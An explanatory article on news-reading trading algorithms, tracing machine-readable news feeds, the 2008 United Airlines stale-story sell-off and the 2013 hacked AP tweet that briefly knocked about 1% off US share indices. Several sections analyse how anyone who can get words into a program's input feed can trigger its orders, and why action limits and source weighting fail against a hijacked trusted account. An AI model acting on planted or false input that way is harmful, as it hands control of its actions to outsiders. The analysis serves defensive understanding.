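# News-Reading Trading Algorithms and the 2013 Associated Press Tweet Crash

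## What a news-reading trading program can do and what it can read

The AP tweet crash was a brief fall and recovery of US share prices on 23 April 2013. Hackers had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) put the fall at 140 points, about 1% of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the market regained it within minutes. The press also called the episode the "hash crash" or "hack crash". Much of the blame went to news-reading algorithms, programs that turn text into trading orders without a person deciding each trade. However, nobody has published proof of who sold first.

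### Orders, prices and liquidity

An order is an instruction to an exchange to buy or sell a set quantity of something. A market order trades at whatever price is available at that moment, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. A limit order that can't be matched right away stays in the order book, which is the list of all waiting orders. The price on a news screen is usually the price of the last trade.

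Suppose a share last traded at $100.00 and the book holds these buyers:

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Shares sold here by an order for 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $99.98 | 500 | 500 |
| $99.90 | 500 | 500 |
| $99.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $99.00 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Somebody now sends an order to sell 3,000 shares at any price down to $99.00. The exchange matches the order with the highest bids first. The last shares sell for $99.00, so the price has dropped 1% although nothing has happened to the company. The seller receives about $99.48 a share on average. If half the buyers at each price had cancelled a moment earlier, the same order would have emptied the book and left 1,000 shares unsold.

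Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and the example shows why it matters as much as the size of the sale. Market makers supply much of it. These firms keep offers to both buy and sell in the book and earn the small gap between the two prices. They can withdraw their offers very quickly, and have reason to when they suspect that the next seller knows something they don't.

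Many market makers are now high-frequency traders. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016), a briefing for the US Congress, uses that term for trading by powerful computers that complete trades within microseconds or milliseconds, and notes that it has no legal definition. Most research finds that such trading improves liquidity on ordinary days. John Coughlan and Alexei Orlov, using account-level records at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, found that markets worked better where high-frequency traders did more of the trading, though aggressive trading in one direction offset some of the gain. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed the wider literature in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 and reached a similar view, but warned that faster markets may bring better liquidity overall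 at the risk of rare but extreme shortages under stress.

An index future is a contract to buy or sell the value of a whole share index on a later date at a price agreed now. The best known is the E-mini S&P 500, which covers 500 large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, so when the index is at 1,600, one contract gives a trader an $80,000 position in the whole market. A trader who hears bad news about the country rather than one company can act on it with a single order.

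A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. In the example above, a holder of 1,500 shares with a stop at $99.25 would start selling when the price fell past that level, even if the holder had heard no news. If the stop's shares reached the book just after the large sale, the remaining buyers at $99.00 would take only 1,000 of them, and the other 500 would have to sell for less. In a study in the CFTC's *Research Papers*, Nicholas Fett and Lihong McPhail found that stop orders execute more often on volatile days and trade in the direction in which the price is already moving.

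A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that pauses trading after a price move of a set size. The pause gives people time to find out why the price moved and gives buyers time to come back.

### How much of the trading is automated

The CFTC's staff studied 30 US futures contracts from January 2013, three months before the AP tweet crash, to December 2018. According to the CFTC (2019), the share of orders placed automatically by computers rose in all the commodity futures markets in the study. Automated orders were smaller than manual ones, stayed in the order book for less time and were almost always limit orders. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reported that by the end of the period, automation accounted for 91% of trading in currency futures and more than two-thirds in livestock, the least automated of the eight markets.

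The staff also found that the volatility of end-of-day prices did not rise along with automation. But a fall that reverses within minutes has almost no effect on closing prices, so this measure would not have detected an event like the AP tweet crash.

In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, another pair of CFTC economists, Haynes and Roberts (2019), measured trading volume on the CME, the largest US futures exchange, between November 2016 and October 2018. Automated systems accounted for 84.4% of volume in currencies, 73.7% in share indices, 71.2% in interest rates and 55.5% in agriculture. Adding up their figures for each product group gives about 70% of the whole market, up from about 65% in the two years before. For E-mini S&P 500 contracts bought or sold on their own rather than as part of a combined trade, the share was 77%. Automated traders also held their positions far more briefly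 than people did, often for less than a minute.

Newer figures come from different data. The IMF put algorithmic trading at about 70% of US share trading and more than half of US futures trading in 2024. The futures figure is lower than the total from the CME data six years earlier, probably because the trades were counted differently and not because manual trading had returned. For shares, *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a study of very fast price jumps, cites an estimate of 92% of US volume for 2019. Its figures for high-frequency trading range from 26% to 61% over 2006–2018, which is unsurprising because the term has no agreed definition.

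By all of these counts, computers do most of the trading in US shares and futures, but none of the counts measures news-reading programs separately. Many automated orders come from programs that carry out a decision a person has already made, for instance by splitting a pension fund's large purchase into hundreds of small ones. A high level of automation therefore doesn't show that machines chose to sell on 23 April 2013. It does mean that, whoever began the selling, programs were on one or both sides of most trades in the market.

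### Small action space, narrow subject, narrow inputs

Here, an agent is anything that maps inputs to actions in pursuit of an objective. In symbols, it is a function π from *O*, the set of inputs it can receive, to *A*, the set of actions it can take. This definition is deliberately broad. *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025) cites the definition shared by the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". A ten-line program that sells whenever a price drops by 0.2% is an agent, though it infers so little that one could argue about whether it counts as AI.

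People often call a trading program "narrow", and the word can mean at least three different things.

A trading program can have a small action space, which is the set of actions it can take. The programs in this story can place, change and cancel orders, but they cannot send an email, rent a server or telephone a journalist. A program allowed to buy or sell one kind of futures contract, at any of 200 price levels and in sizes from 1 to 100, has 2 × 200 × 100 = 40,000 possible new orders to choose from.

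A trading program can be narrow in the sense that it deals with only one kind of question, but this does not limit what information is relevant to it. A program that trades only E-mini S&P 500 futures deals with one price, yet interest rates, wars, epidemics, elections and the president's health can all affect that price.

A program's input range is the set of sources it reads and, through them, the events and people that can affect what it does. A program that reads only one exchange's order book has a narrow input range, while one that reads newspapers and social media has a wide one, even if it trades a single contract.

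A program can be broad in one of these properties and narrow in another. A fund's program might trade shares, metals and currencies all over the world using only past prices, so it covers a broad subject with few kinds of input. An office assistant might have a large action space, with broad access to a company's computers, but a small input range because it works only from a fixed folder of files. The news-reading algorithm has a small action space and often a narrow subject, but it takes inputs from almost anywhere.

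The part of a program that trades may receive a sentence from the news as a single number between −1 and 1, but anyone whose words enter the feed can affect that number. Gandel described how services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters tagged individual words in articles and gave each a sentiment ranking, and how trading computers added up the rankings to judge whether the news was good or bad for a company or for the whole market. A sentence containing "bombing", "White House", "Obama" and "injured" would presumably have scored very badly.

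The raw text is also too varied to test in full. Twitter allowed 140 characters in 2013, and the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard can form roughly 1 followed by 277 zeros different messages of that length. A developer can check every order on a list of 40,000 but can test only a sample of possible messages, and a sample of past news will mostly contain true reports from unhacked accounts.

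### Two programs with the same permissions

A firm might run two programs, each allowed to trade up to ten E-mini S&P 500 contracts and do nothing else. The price program sells ten contracts if the index future drops 0.2% within five seconds. The news program follows the same rule, but also reads a scored news feed and sells ten contracts when the score for the US market falls below −0.8.

The news program and the price program are permitted to send the same kinds of orders, so a risk manager could set the same limits for both.

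The two programs differ in who can make them sell. An outsider can set off the price program only by moving the price, which means either trading and risking money or filling the order book with deceptive offers, which is illegal. Anyone who can get the right words into the feed can set off the news program, so whoever wrote the false AP tweet did not need a brokerage account.

News can also affect the price program indirectly. If enough other traders believe a false report and sell, the price falls by 0.2% and the price program sells too. Gandel thought it likely that programs that follow the market had joined the selling in this way. But a false report affects the price program only after other traders have believed it and sold, while the news program can respond before any person has read it.

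Firms now draw on much more text than one scored feed. Lim and colleagues report that asset managers use language-processing software to find signals in news articles, research reports, social media posts and company filings, among other sources. Not all of that software trades. The IMF found in 2024 that firms more often used advanced AI to produce a signal for an existing system, with a human trader who might make the final decision. Such a program has an even smaller action space because it can only report a score, and its influence depends on how readily the trader acts on that score.

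### Does confining the actions make the program safe?

There are good reasons to think so. A program that can only place orders cannot copy itself to another machine, move the firm's money to a stranger or persuade anyone in conversation. The exchange records everything it does, and its owner can cap the size of each order and the total loss, and switch it off at the end of the day. The participants the IMF consulted in 2024 reasoned in much the same way when they expected trading models to keep working within predefined rules for some years.

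An order changes a price that everyone else is using, and a program can cause large losses just by sending orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025) describes a case from August 2012 at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. A faulty program, which used no AI, mistakenly placed about $7 billion of orders in more than 150 stocks in less than an hour, and Knight lost $460 million.

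However, limits on actions can catch failures like Knight's. The orders were far too many and too large, and a cap, or a rule that a person must approve trading above a certain sum, might have stopped them early. A news-reading algorithm acting on a false report is harder to catch. Its code may have no faults, and its order may be within every limit and identical to the one it should send if the report were true. The order specifies which contract to sell, how many and at what price, but not the reason for the sale, so a check on orders alone cannot distinguish a sale based on a true report from one based on a false report.

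## How computers came to trade on the news before April 2013

The first programs to trade on news used figures such as employment and inflation, which governments publish at scheduled times. Traders know beforehand what economists expect, so a program can subtract the expected figure from the published one and trade on the difference, with almost no language to interpret. *Don't make a hash of it!*, an article in The Trade, a magazine for professional investors, traces automated news trading to these programs and says that it later expanded to tools that scan breaking stories. This change let more people affect a program's orders. Only a few officials can alter an employment figure, but thousands of journalists write stories, and by 2013 some programs were reading posts that anyone could write.

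### Tagged news feeds

Ordinary news stories were hard for programs to use because publishers wrote them for people. Apama (2007), a company that sold software to trading firms, said this was why automated decisions on breaking news had been so difficult. News agencies addressed the problem by selling machine-readable news, a feed with tags that programs can act on directly.

Reuters launched two such products at the end of 2006, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo News Feeds Evolve, Seek Traction* (2007). One was a live feed, in which Reuters tagged each item with the companies, sectors and data it contained. The other was an archive that let customers replay old stories in order, match them with Reuters' record of past prices and see how the market had reacted to each one, according to Finextra's *Reuters offers real-time news for algorithmic trading*. A firm could then back-test a trading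 rule by running it on past data before risking money on it.

Dow Jones (2007) announced its Elementized News Feed in March 2007 and opened it for trading on 2 April. The feed put each fact in its own labelled field, so a program could find the earnings figure without parsing a sentence, and the company promised that programs could act on breaking news "in milliseconds". At first it covered economic indicators from major countries and company news from the US and UK. That October, Dow Jones added merger announcements, analysts' upgrades and downgrades, and tags that alerted traders to significant and unexpected news about bankruptcies, executive changes and corrected accounts.

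Reuters, meanwhile, had started to score the tone of news. In April 2007 it added software from a company called Corpora to produce the summed word scores described earlier, according to Daily Research News Online's *Reuters Adds Instant Media Analysis to Trading Mix* (2007). This was a big step because a sentiment score is software's estimate of what a writer meant, unlike an earnings figure in a labelled field, which is either right or wrong.

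Thomson Reuters, formed when Thomson bought Reuters, also extended its archive back to 1987 and added 27 outside sources. WatersTechnology's *Thomson Reuters Deepens NewsScope* lists among them PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. Companies write their own press releases, so trading firms could now build trading rules on text that no journalist had checked.

### Evidence that text predicts returns

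Several academic studies gave firms a reason to pay for sentiment scores. In the best known, from 2007, Paul Tetlock measured the tone of "Abreast of the Market", a *Wall Street Journal* column about share prices. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) summarises his findings. After an unusually negative column, the Dow Jones Industrial Average tended to fall over the next few days and then rebound. Unusually high or low pessimism also predicted heavy trading.

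If the gloomy columns had contained new facts about companies, prices should have stayed down. The temporary fall looks more like a change in investors' mood, and anyone who sold because of the column had to buy back before prices recovered to keep the profit.

News about individual companies seems to have been more informative. Tetlock and two co-authors found in 2008 that a higher share of negative words in articles about a company predicted lower earnings, even after allowing for analysts' forecasts and past accounts. Share prices took a day to respond to the negative wording, which left time for a fast reader to sell first. Sinha (2009) used Thomson Reuters' sentiment scores and found that buying shares in companies with positive news and selling shares in those with negative news produced a profit.

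These studies followed prices over days or longer, so they are better evidence for reading the news than for reacting to it within milliseconds. Another Tetlock study, from 2009, found that the price move after a story was more likely to reverse if the story repeated old information, which gave firms a reason to check whether a story was new.

### How a headline becomes an order

The steps below are simplified, because the feeds and the programs that used them differed in their details and trading firms rarely publish their rules.

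1. The program identifies the companies, people and places in the text. People can get this wrong as well. Emanuel Derman, in *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, repeats a known case in which investors confused the telephone company MCI with a far smaller one, whose share price moved on MCI's news.
2. It scores relevance, meaning how much the story concerns the thing that the program trades. For a program that trades the whole US market, an attack on the president would score 1 and a kitchen fire in Ohio close to 0.
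3. It checks novelty by comparing the story with earlier ones. Without this step, the program might sell again each time another newspaper repeated the same report.
4. It scores sentiment, here from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good.
5. It weights the source by its reputation.
6. It combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold and, if the result passes, sends an order.

The feed's seller may do some of this work and the trading firm the rest. The London Stock Exchange Group, which now sells the Reuters feed, scores every story for sentiment, relevance and novelty (LSEG, 2023). By 2013, the feeds also took account of a source's reputation and where a tweet was sent from, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

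All of the values in the following example are invented. A program treats a story as new or ignores it, then multiplies the three remaining scores:

score = sentiment × relevance × source weight

The algorithm sells index futures if the score is below −0.5. The story is one sentence reporting that explosions at the White House have injured the president.

| Who posts the sentence | Sentiment | Relevance | Source weight | Score | Result |
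|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP, reporting a real attack | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −0.76 | Sell |
| An unknown account | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.08 | No trade |
| A hacker using AP's account | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.95 | −0.76 | Sell |

Source weighting works well against unknown accounts, because the program will ignore a stranger's post about the White House. But the weight is assigned to the account regardless of who is posting, so a hacker who takes over AP's account gets AP's weight of 0.95.

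The firm can't solve this by trusting AP less. With these numbers, the program sells on this sentence whenever the source weight is above 0.625, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the firm lowered AP's weight to 0.6, the hacker's message would score −0.48 and the program would do nothing. But it would also do nothing if AP reported a real attack, and the firm pays to learn of real attacks early.

A source's record on ordinary news is little help in judging an extraordinary claim. Suppose that on any given day there is a one-in-a-million chance of a real explosion that injures the president, and the same chance that hackers take over AP's account and falsely report one. If AP is certain to report a real explosion, then a tweet reporting one has only a 50% chance of being true, however accurate AP is on other news. These odds are hypothetical, but account theft was a known risk. The New York Times'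 *Twitter Speaks, Markets Listen and Fears Rise* (2013) counted AP's as the sixth prominent Twitter account that hackers had taken over in recent months, after those of CBS, NPR, the BBC and others.

There were other reasons to doubt the false tweet. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* points out that the tweet capitalized "Explosions" and used the president's first name, neither of which was AP's normal style, and that no independent source had confirmed the report. The formula above does not account for any of this. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reports that some firms had more demanding programs that examined dozens of other variables before acting on a tweet, including whether other verified sources had reported the same thing.

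A program that only adds up word scores ignores negation. If "explosions" scores −0.5 and "injured" scores −0.3, the denial "No explosions at the White House and the president is not injured" scores −0.8, the same as the false report. Better software can handle words like "no" and "not", but a firm has to anticipate the problem and test for it.

A trading algorithm may use a news alert to stop trading or to speed up its buying or selling, according to The Trade. If a market maker's program stops trading, liquidity falls even though the program has sold nothing.

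### The United Airlines story of September 2008

The novelty check failed, or was missing, in the best-studied case of a false report before 2013. On 10 December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that UAL, the parent company of United Airlines, had filed for bankruptcy. The company later recovered. Nearly six years after the article was published, it appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper with the same owner as the *Tribune*.

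In *Update on United Airlines story*, Cohen (2008) gave Google's account of what happened next. Google's crawler, the program that finds pages for its search engine, visited the list at 10:17 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday 6 September and did not find the article. On its next visit, at 10:36 p.m., it found a new link and followed it. The article had no date, and Google News treated it as new.

Nobody has established how the article got onto the list. Ovide and Vascellaro (2008), in *UAL Story Blame Is Placed on Computer*, reported one innocent explanation, in which storms had sent people looking for news about flight delays and a few clicks had been enough to list the article. Some investors suspected manipulation, but a spokesman for the *Tribune*'s owner said there was no sign of fraud. Either way, anonymous readers of a local newspaper's website could apparently put an old story in front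 of Google's crawler.

On Monday morning a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a small research firm, searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008". Richard Lehmann, the firm's publisher, told the Los Angeles Times that the reporter found the article on a page dated 6 September 2008 and took it for fresh news (*Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, 2008). The reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, the paid screens professional investors use to follow markets, at about 10:53 a.m. Eastern time.

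Carvalho and colleagues, economists who studied the case at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reconstructed the price moves. UAL shares stood at $11.85 when the summary went out. They began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below the previous close. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading at about 11:07, by which time the price was back to around $8. Trading resumed at 12:30 p.m. near $11.25, and the shares ended the day at $10.92, down 11.2%.

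The sources disagree about when the first denial appeared on Bloomberg. Carvalho and colleagues put it at 11:16, while *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, puts it at 11:06. Either way, the price had stopped falling at least six minutes earlier. Some buyers had presumably checked the story or decided that $3 was too cheap even for a company in trouble. Anyone who opened the article could have seen a clue, since it gave UAL's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12.

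#### How long the damage lasted

To measure the effect, Carvalho and colleagues had to estimate what the shares would have done without the false report. They assumed that UAL's return in any period depended on three other returns:

r(UAL) − r(f) = c + β₁[r(market) − r(f)] + β₂[r(airlines) − r(f)] + β₃[r(oil) − r(f)] + e

Here r(f) is the return on a safe investment, c is a constant, the β values measure how strongly UAL's shares respond to each factor, and e is the part of the return that the factors don't explain. They estimated these values from price data at 15-minute intervals between 3 March and 5 September 2008, the last trading day before the event. The model explained about 40% of the variation in UAL's returns. They then used the actual movements of the market, airline shares and oil after 8 September to calculate the path that UAL's share price would have followed.

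The estimate's margin of error grows with the square root of the number of intervals. One standard error was about 1.3% for a single interval. A trading day has 26 intervals, so after three days one standard error was about 1.3% × √78, or 11.5%, and two were about 23%. At the end of the third day, UAL's shares were still more than two standard errors below the estimated price. For the rest of the week after the event, they traded on average 19% below it. They did not catch up until 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the day of the event, and then stayed within 0.3% of the estimate on average until 24 September.

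The economists tested several explanations for the slow recovery. The shares might have become harder to trade, but the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, and trading volume was if anything higher than expected. Investors might have become more nervous about the quality of news about UAL, but the shares weren't unusually volatile on the following days. The economists also considered UAL's links to the banks, since Lehman Brothers collapsed a week later, but adding a measure of the banks' health to the model made almost no difference. *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), their short version for general readers, leaves the question unanswered.

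A single event can't settle the question either, because the model's estimate of the false report's effect includes every unexplained movement in UAL's shares, even those caused by other company news during a very bad week for financial markets. But the timing of the first fall leaves little doubt that the false report caused it, and other airlines' shares fell at the same moment. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways lost between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points, although nobody had reported anything about them. Together with UAL, they were worth about $3.5 billion less at the bottom. The other four airlines' shares also took about a week to return to the levels the model predicted.

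#### Machines or people

Newspapers quickly blamed computers for the selling. HotHardware's *Internet Bots* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that programs trading on headlines and earnings data had started to sell UAL shares by mistake. Derman doubted that anyone would let a machine detect news and trade on it without first glancing at the story. He thought it more likely that hasty people had started the selling and momentum programs had then added to it.

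The timing gives his view some support. The sharp fall began about four minutes after the summary reached Bloomberg, while a program could have sold within a second. The *Wall Street Journal* put the headline at about 10:45, which would make the delay longer. According to Carvalho and colleagues, a study of the day's trades by Ying Lei and Gang Li found that trades became more frequent but no larger during the sharp moves, and that traders were using orders designed to take what was available on several exchanges at once. That pattern would fit programs following the price, but it doesn't identify who traded first.

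People had traded on old news well before this. Carvalho and colleagues cite EntreMed, a biotechnology company whose shares jumped after a front-page *New York Times* article about a discovery. *Nature* had published the discovery more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had already covered it in a less prominent article.

The United story had also been on the web for about 33 hours before it reached Bloomberg, including the first 83 minutes of Monday's trading, when UAL's shares hardly moved. CJR concludes that the Bloomberg terminal did more damage than the web. Bloomberg had labelled the item as coming from an outside firm, but traders seem to have acted on it because it appeared on a screen they relied on. A program that assigned a weight to each feed could make the same mistake if it scored the channel and ignored the item's original source.

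### Tweets as an input, 2009 to 2013

In 2009, less than a year after the United episode, the software company StreamBase released a Twitter connection for its trading software. Global Custodian's *StreamBase Now Connected To Twitter* reported that the software could take in the content, hashtags and frequency of tweets, and that StreamBase had built the connection for clients it would not name. Institutional Investor's *Twitter-Fed Trade Flow* reported that a couple of hedge funds were working with StreamBase to include Twitter in their trading systems.

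Objections came immediately. Finextra's *Traders to tap Twitter?* (2009) called Twitter a notoriously unreliable source and warned that people could use the technology to spread disinformation. Paul Penrose, commenting under the article, argued that the more seriously traders took Twitter, the more worthwhile it would become to post lies there, and the less anyone could trust it. His argument is persuasive about anonymous accounts. A firm could answer that it would follow only established news organisations, but this works only if those organisations keep control of their accounts.

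Many firms weren't reading single tweets. Daly's *The Curious Case of Social Media* suggested that one person's opinion mattered less than the combined mood of many, and mentioned Indiana University research said to predict the direction of the Dow from the mood of tweets about 90% of the time. That figure deserves suspicion, since anyone could have become rich from it if it had held up in real trading. Averaging does protect a program against one false message, because a single tweet among millions hardly changes the mood. It's much less useful for breaking news, where the first report is valuable because few others have appeared yet.

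Specialist companies then made it easier to find that first report. DataSift, which started in 2011, filtered posts and delivered the relevant ones within two to three milliseconds. It had more than 20 financial clients by April 2013, according to The New York Times. Dataminr bought access to every public tweet, nearly 400 million a day, compared with the two million StreamBase had estimated in 2009. Fortune's *Should Bloomberg be afraid of Twitter?* (2013) describes how Dataminr's software looked for sudden bursts of activity that matched a client's list of topics. Dataminr was among the first to alert clients to Osama bin Laden's death, and it would also send alerts about the false AP tweet.

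Trading programs also became cheaper to build. Alexei Miller of DataArt, a software developer, told Rogow that a firm could test a trading idea for $10,000, down from a million. Miller's company sells this kind of work, so he had an interest in saying so, but a programmer at a high-speed trading firm also thought a computer science student could write a keyword-reading program in less than a day.

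It isn't known how many firms traded on tweets by April 2013. According to Gandel, Harvard professor Chris Malloy estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of high-frequency trading firms were evaluating whether to add news articles and similar material to their algorithms. That estimate counts firms that were only considering the change, and it isn't limited to Twitter.

On 2 April 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, said that companies could use social media to announce important news. The question had come up after Reed Hastings, the head of Netflix, wrote on Facebook that customers were watching more than a billion hours of video a month, and Netflix's shares rose. On 4 April Bloomberg added selected tweets, labelled as Twitter messages, to its terminals, which had more than 310,000 subscribers.

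The SEC's decision contributed less to the market's vulnerability than The New York Times claimed. The decision was about companies announcing their own news, whereas AP was reporting on the White House, and trading firms had been able to read tweets for almost four years. However, a Bloomberg manager cited the decision when explaining why the company had put tweets on its terminals, so it probably helped bring tweets to more professional traders. The false AP tweet appeared on those terminals 19 days after the feature began.

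Few false reports had done much harm to the market as a whole. The Week's *How Twitter fueled a market swoon* cites two Businessweek writers who considered such cases rare. Their example was a false report in 2011 about Apple founder Steve Jobs, after which Apple's shares dipped 1% and quickly rebounded.

Gandel recounts that Jamais Cascio, a fellow at the Institute for the Future, a think tank, predicted in a 2012 blog post that hackers would place a false story on a major news organisation's website, automated Twitter accounts would repeat it, and the market would crash. The hackers of 2013 instead used AP's own Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers, so they had less need of automated accounts.

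## The false tweet and the market's fall and recovery

The hackers got into AP's Twitter account through spearphishing, in which an attacker researches a target and sends an email that seems to come from somebody trustworthy, with a link to a fake login page. The *Indictment USA v. Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar* (2018), which a grand jury in Virginia returned, attributes the attack to the Syrian Electronic Army (SEA), a group of hackers who supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. On 23 April 2013 they allegedly emailed AP staff from an account at the UN refugee agency that they had already broken into. At least one employee clicked the link and typed in a login for AP's server, which the hackers used to reach the Twitter account, change the password and post the false report.

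Eight days earlier, according to the indictment, the group had used an account at the same agency to collect the logins of more than 40 people at the US broadcaster NPR. AP reporter Mike Baker wrote that the hack came less than an hour after some AP staff received an "impressively disguised" email, according to Nextgov's *Hacked AP Twitter feed purporting White House explosions implodes financial markets* (2013). A leaked message suggests that AP's security staff knew of the email shortly before the hack, although AP did not confirm to iMediaEthics (2013) that the message was genuine.

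### The charges

On 22 March 2016 the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, announced charges against three Syrians. Ahmad Umar Agha, known online as "The Pro", and Firas Dardar, "The Shadow", were charged with a conspiracy that included a hoax about a terrorist attack. The FBI offered $100,000 for information leading to their arrest. Some of the court papers dated from June 2014, according to Courthouse News' *Charges Unsealed in Va. Against Syrian Hackers* (2016), so prosecutors had kept the case secret for almost two years.

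The third man, Peter Romar, faced separate charges over a scheme to extort money from businesses. He pleaded guilty in September 2016 after Germany extradited him, and a judge sentenced him to time served. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Agha and Dardar were still at large when the grand jury indicted them in May 2018. Romar's plea concerned only the extortion scheme, so no court had yet ruled on the allegation about the AP tweet. But the SEA claimed responsibility for the tweet, and the hackers had posted "Syrian Electronic Army was Here" on a second AP account.

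### From the tweet to the denials

The false tweet read, "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The most exact times come from *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), which studies how market makers in Toronto responded to the tweet. The table also uses times from Bloomberg's *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013) and ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). All times are Eastern.

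| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:07:50 | The hackers post the false tweet | Baldauf and Mollner |
| About 1:08:05 | The first high-frequency trading firms react, by one analyst's estimate | Gandel |
| By 1:10 | The S&P 500 reaches its low | Wang and colleagues |
| 1:10:02 | AP reporter Sam Hananel tweets that hackers have taken over the account | Baldauf and Mollner |
| 1:10:06 | Evan McMorris-Santoro, a reporter inside the White House, tweets that the account seems hacked | Baldauf and Mollner |
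| About 1:13 | The S&P 500 has recovered | Wang and colleagues |
| By about 1:17 | AP's press office and Washington staff have disclosed the hack | ABC News |
| About 1:22 | Twitter suspends the account | ABC News |

The first clear denial came 132 seconds after the false tweet, and the market turned at almost the same moment. In Toronto, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell for just over two minutes and then recovered as quickly. Baldauf and Mollner warn that the exchange's clock and Twitter's may not have matched exactly, so the data can't show whether the first traders bought a few seconds before or after the denial. In the United Airlines case, by contrast, the price had stopped falling well before the first denial.

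Some people doubted the report before anyone had denied it. Within 60 seconds, several Twitter users were asking whether it was true, according to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of research on false content. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House. The client was looking at the building and saw nothing unusual. Another floor trader, Andrew Frankel, told The New York Times that traders realised the tweet was a hoax because television showed nothing about an explosion. AP's news wire, which supplies newspapers and broadcasters, never carried the report, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

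White House spokesman Jay Carney then told reporters that the president was fine, adding "I was just with him". AP used its other accounts to warn that the tweet was false, and later suspended those too until it was sure they were secure. The main account stayed offline for about 20 hours.

The sources disagree about how fast the tweet spread. ABC News counted about 4,000 retweets in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account, while D'Errico, Stefani and colleagues (2013), in *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation*, reported about 4,000 in the first minute and more afterward. ABC's figure seems more likely, since it is a total up to the suspension and D'Errico and colleagues don't explain where theirs came from. Retweets added to an audience that already included AP's own followers and users of Bloomberg's terminals.

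#### Clues in the tweet's data

A program could have found other reasons to suspect the tweet. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) describes COMPA, a tool that builds a profile of how an account normally behaves and flags messages that don't fit. When its developers compared the false tweet with AP's profile, most of the features they checked didn't match. AP normally posted through a publishing application called SocialFlow, but this tweet came from the Twitter website. AP also consistently included a link to more information, and this tweet had none. Only the time of day and the language matched the profile.

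COMPA analysed data that Twitter supplied to outside developers, so a trading firm could have run a similar check. It would not have caught every attacker, because a hacker who knew about the profile could imitate it. But a program could finish the check without waiting for a second news report, because the check doesn't require verifying the tweet's claim.

### How far prices moved

| Market | Largest move |
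|---|---|
| S&P 500 | about 1,578 to 1,563.03 (−0.95%) |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 14,697 to 14,554 (−0.97%) |
| VIX | 13.6 to 14.87 (+9.3%) |
| Exxon Mobil, Apple, Johnson & Johnson, Microsoft | about −1% each |
| Canada's S&P/TSX Composite | −0.3% |
| Brazil's Bovespa | −0.5% |

The Dow figures are from AP's report, which MPR News published as *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), and the rest are from Wang and colleagues. The VIX measures how much movement in the S&P 500 traders expect over the next month, based on the prices they pay for options. It usually rises when shares fall.

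Before the tweet, the S&P 500 was up about 1% on the day. The fall erased nearly all of that gain, leaving the index about half a point above the previous day's close. The Dow briefly dipped below its previous close. Both indexes then recovered and ended the day about 1% higher, the S&P 500 at 1,578.78 and the Dow at 14,719.46. The VIX finished 6.3% lower than the day before.

Traders who believed the report moved money into assets they expected to hold their value in a crisis. On the floor of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, they sold S&P futures and bought futures on ten-year US government bonds, according to a news report that Forno sent to a mailing list that afternoon (*False Rumor of Explosion at White House Causes Stocks to Briefly Plunge*, 2013). Bond prices rose, so their yields fell, and the yen rose against the dollar. Gold gained $5 an ounce and then returned to $1,409, according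 to the International Business Times. The gain was only about a third of 1%, which may be why *I Survived the Flash Crash of ’13* (2013), a post on the market blog The Reformed Broker, said that gold hadn't rallied at all. The oil market was also unsettled for a few minutes.

Many securities didn't fall. Baldauf and Mollner found that by 1:10:00, 489 of the 2,367 securities on the Toronto exchange were down, 219 were up and 1,405 had not changed. They could not classify the other 254. Mining companies tended to rise and banks to fall. Traders seem to have reacted to the content of the tweet by betting on which businesses an attack would help or harm.

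#### Liquidity during the fall

According to *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*, a Reuters report in The Fiscal Times, more than 620,000 E-mini S&P 500 contracts traded between 1:09 and 1:12. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, which was at about 1,570, so together they were worth roughly $49 billion. More than 180,000 ten-year Treasury futures also changed hands.

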